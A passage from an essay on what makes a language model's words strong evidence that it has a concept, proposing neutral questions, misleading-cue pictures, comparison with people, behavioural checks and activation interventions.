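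If Piantadosi and Hill are right, good use of words is more than a sign that a model has a concept. But this doesn't make a single good description or definition much more convincing. GPT-4o used words both when it explained the rhyme scheme and when it failed to write the poem. The explanation exercised a few of the relevant connections, and the poem exercised others. Piantadosi and Hill also say that we can't determine what a model means from its design or training and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Their view therefore gives us more reason to test a wide range of uses.

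### What makes verbal evidence strong

A model's description of a medical professional giving a boy an injection is weak evidence about its concept of an injection if the picture also shows a uniform, a clinic and a crying child, because the model could guess the word from these cues. The description is better evidence if the model still mentions an injection when the picture shows only the needle and the arm. The question should also be neutral, because "What is the nurse injecting?" already implies an injection.

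Unfamiliar cases are a stronger test when the cues point to the wrong answer, as they did in Pfungst's tests of Hans. For example, the nurse could be drawing on the boy's arm with a pen, or a farmer could be vaccinating a cow in a field. A model that relies on uniforms and clinics should get both wrong. People should see the same pictures, because if they disagree about a case, a model's answer to it is weak evidence of whether the model shares their concept. The main weakness of the original potemkin study is that it didn't make this comparison.

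What a model says is also better evidence of its concepts if it agrees with what the model does when it isn't describing anything. Researchers could have it sort pictures, or let it control a robot that has to keep people away from used needles. Sorting is only partly independent of words if the model gives its choices in writing. Actions are a better check, because a model can describe a good strategy and almost never follow it, as GPT-4.1-mini did.

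Interventions provide the most direct evidence when researchers predict the result in advance. Replacing the syringe in the picture with a pen should change the description, but changing the colour of the wall should not. Researchers need to change the picture itself, because in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, real blur affected recognition but telling models about blur did not. Changing the state inside the model that supposedly represents an injection should affect not only that word but also the model's explanation of why the boy is upset and its prediction of what the nurse will do next. If a random change of the same size has the same effects, the researchers may simply have disrupted the model.

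Passing several such tests is convincing only if the model could fail them for different reasons. A hundred pictures of nurses with pens would mostly test the same shortcut, while a picture of a cow, a sorting task and a change to the model's activations would each rule out a different explanation. Anyone with access to a model can show it pictures or give it a sorting task, but changing its activations requires an open model or the developer's cooperation, and many of the most widely used models are not open.
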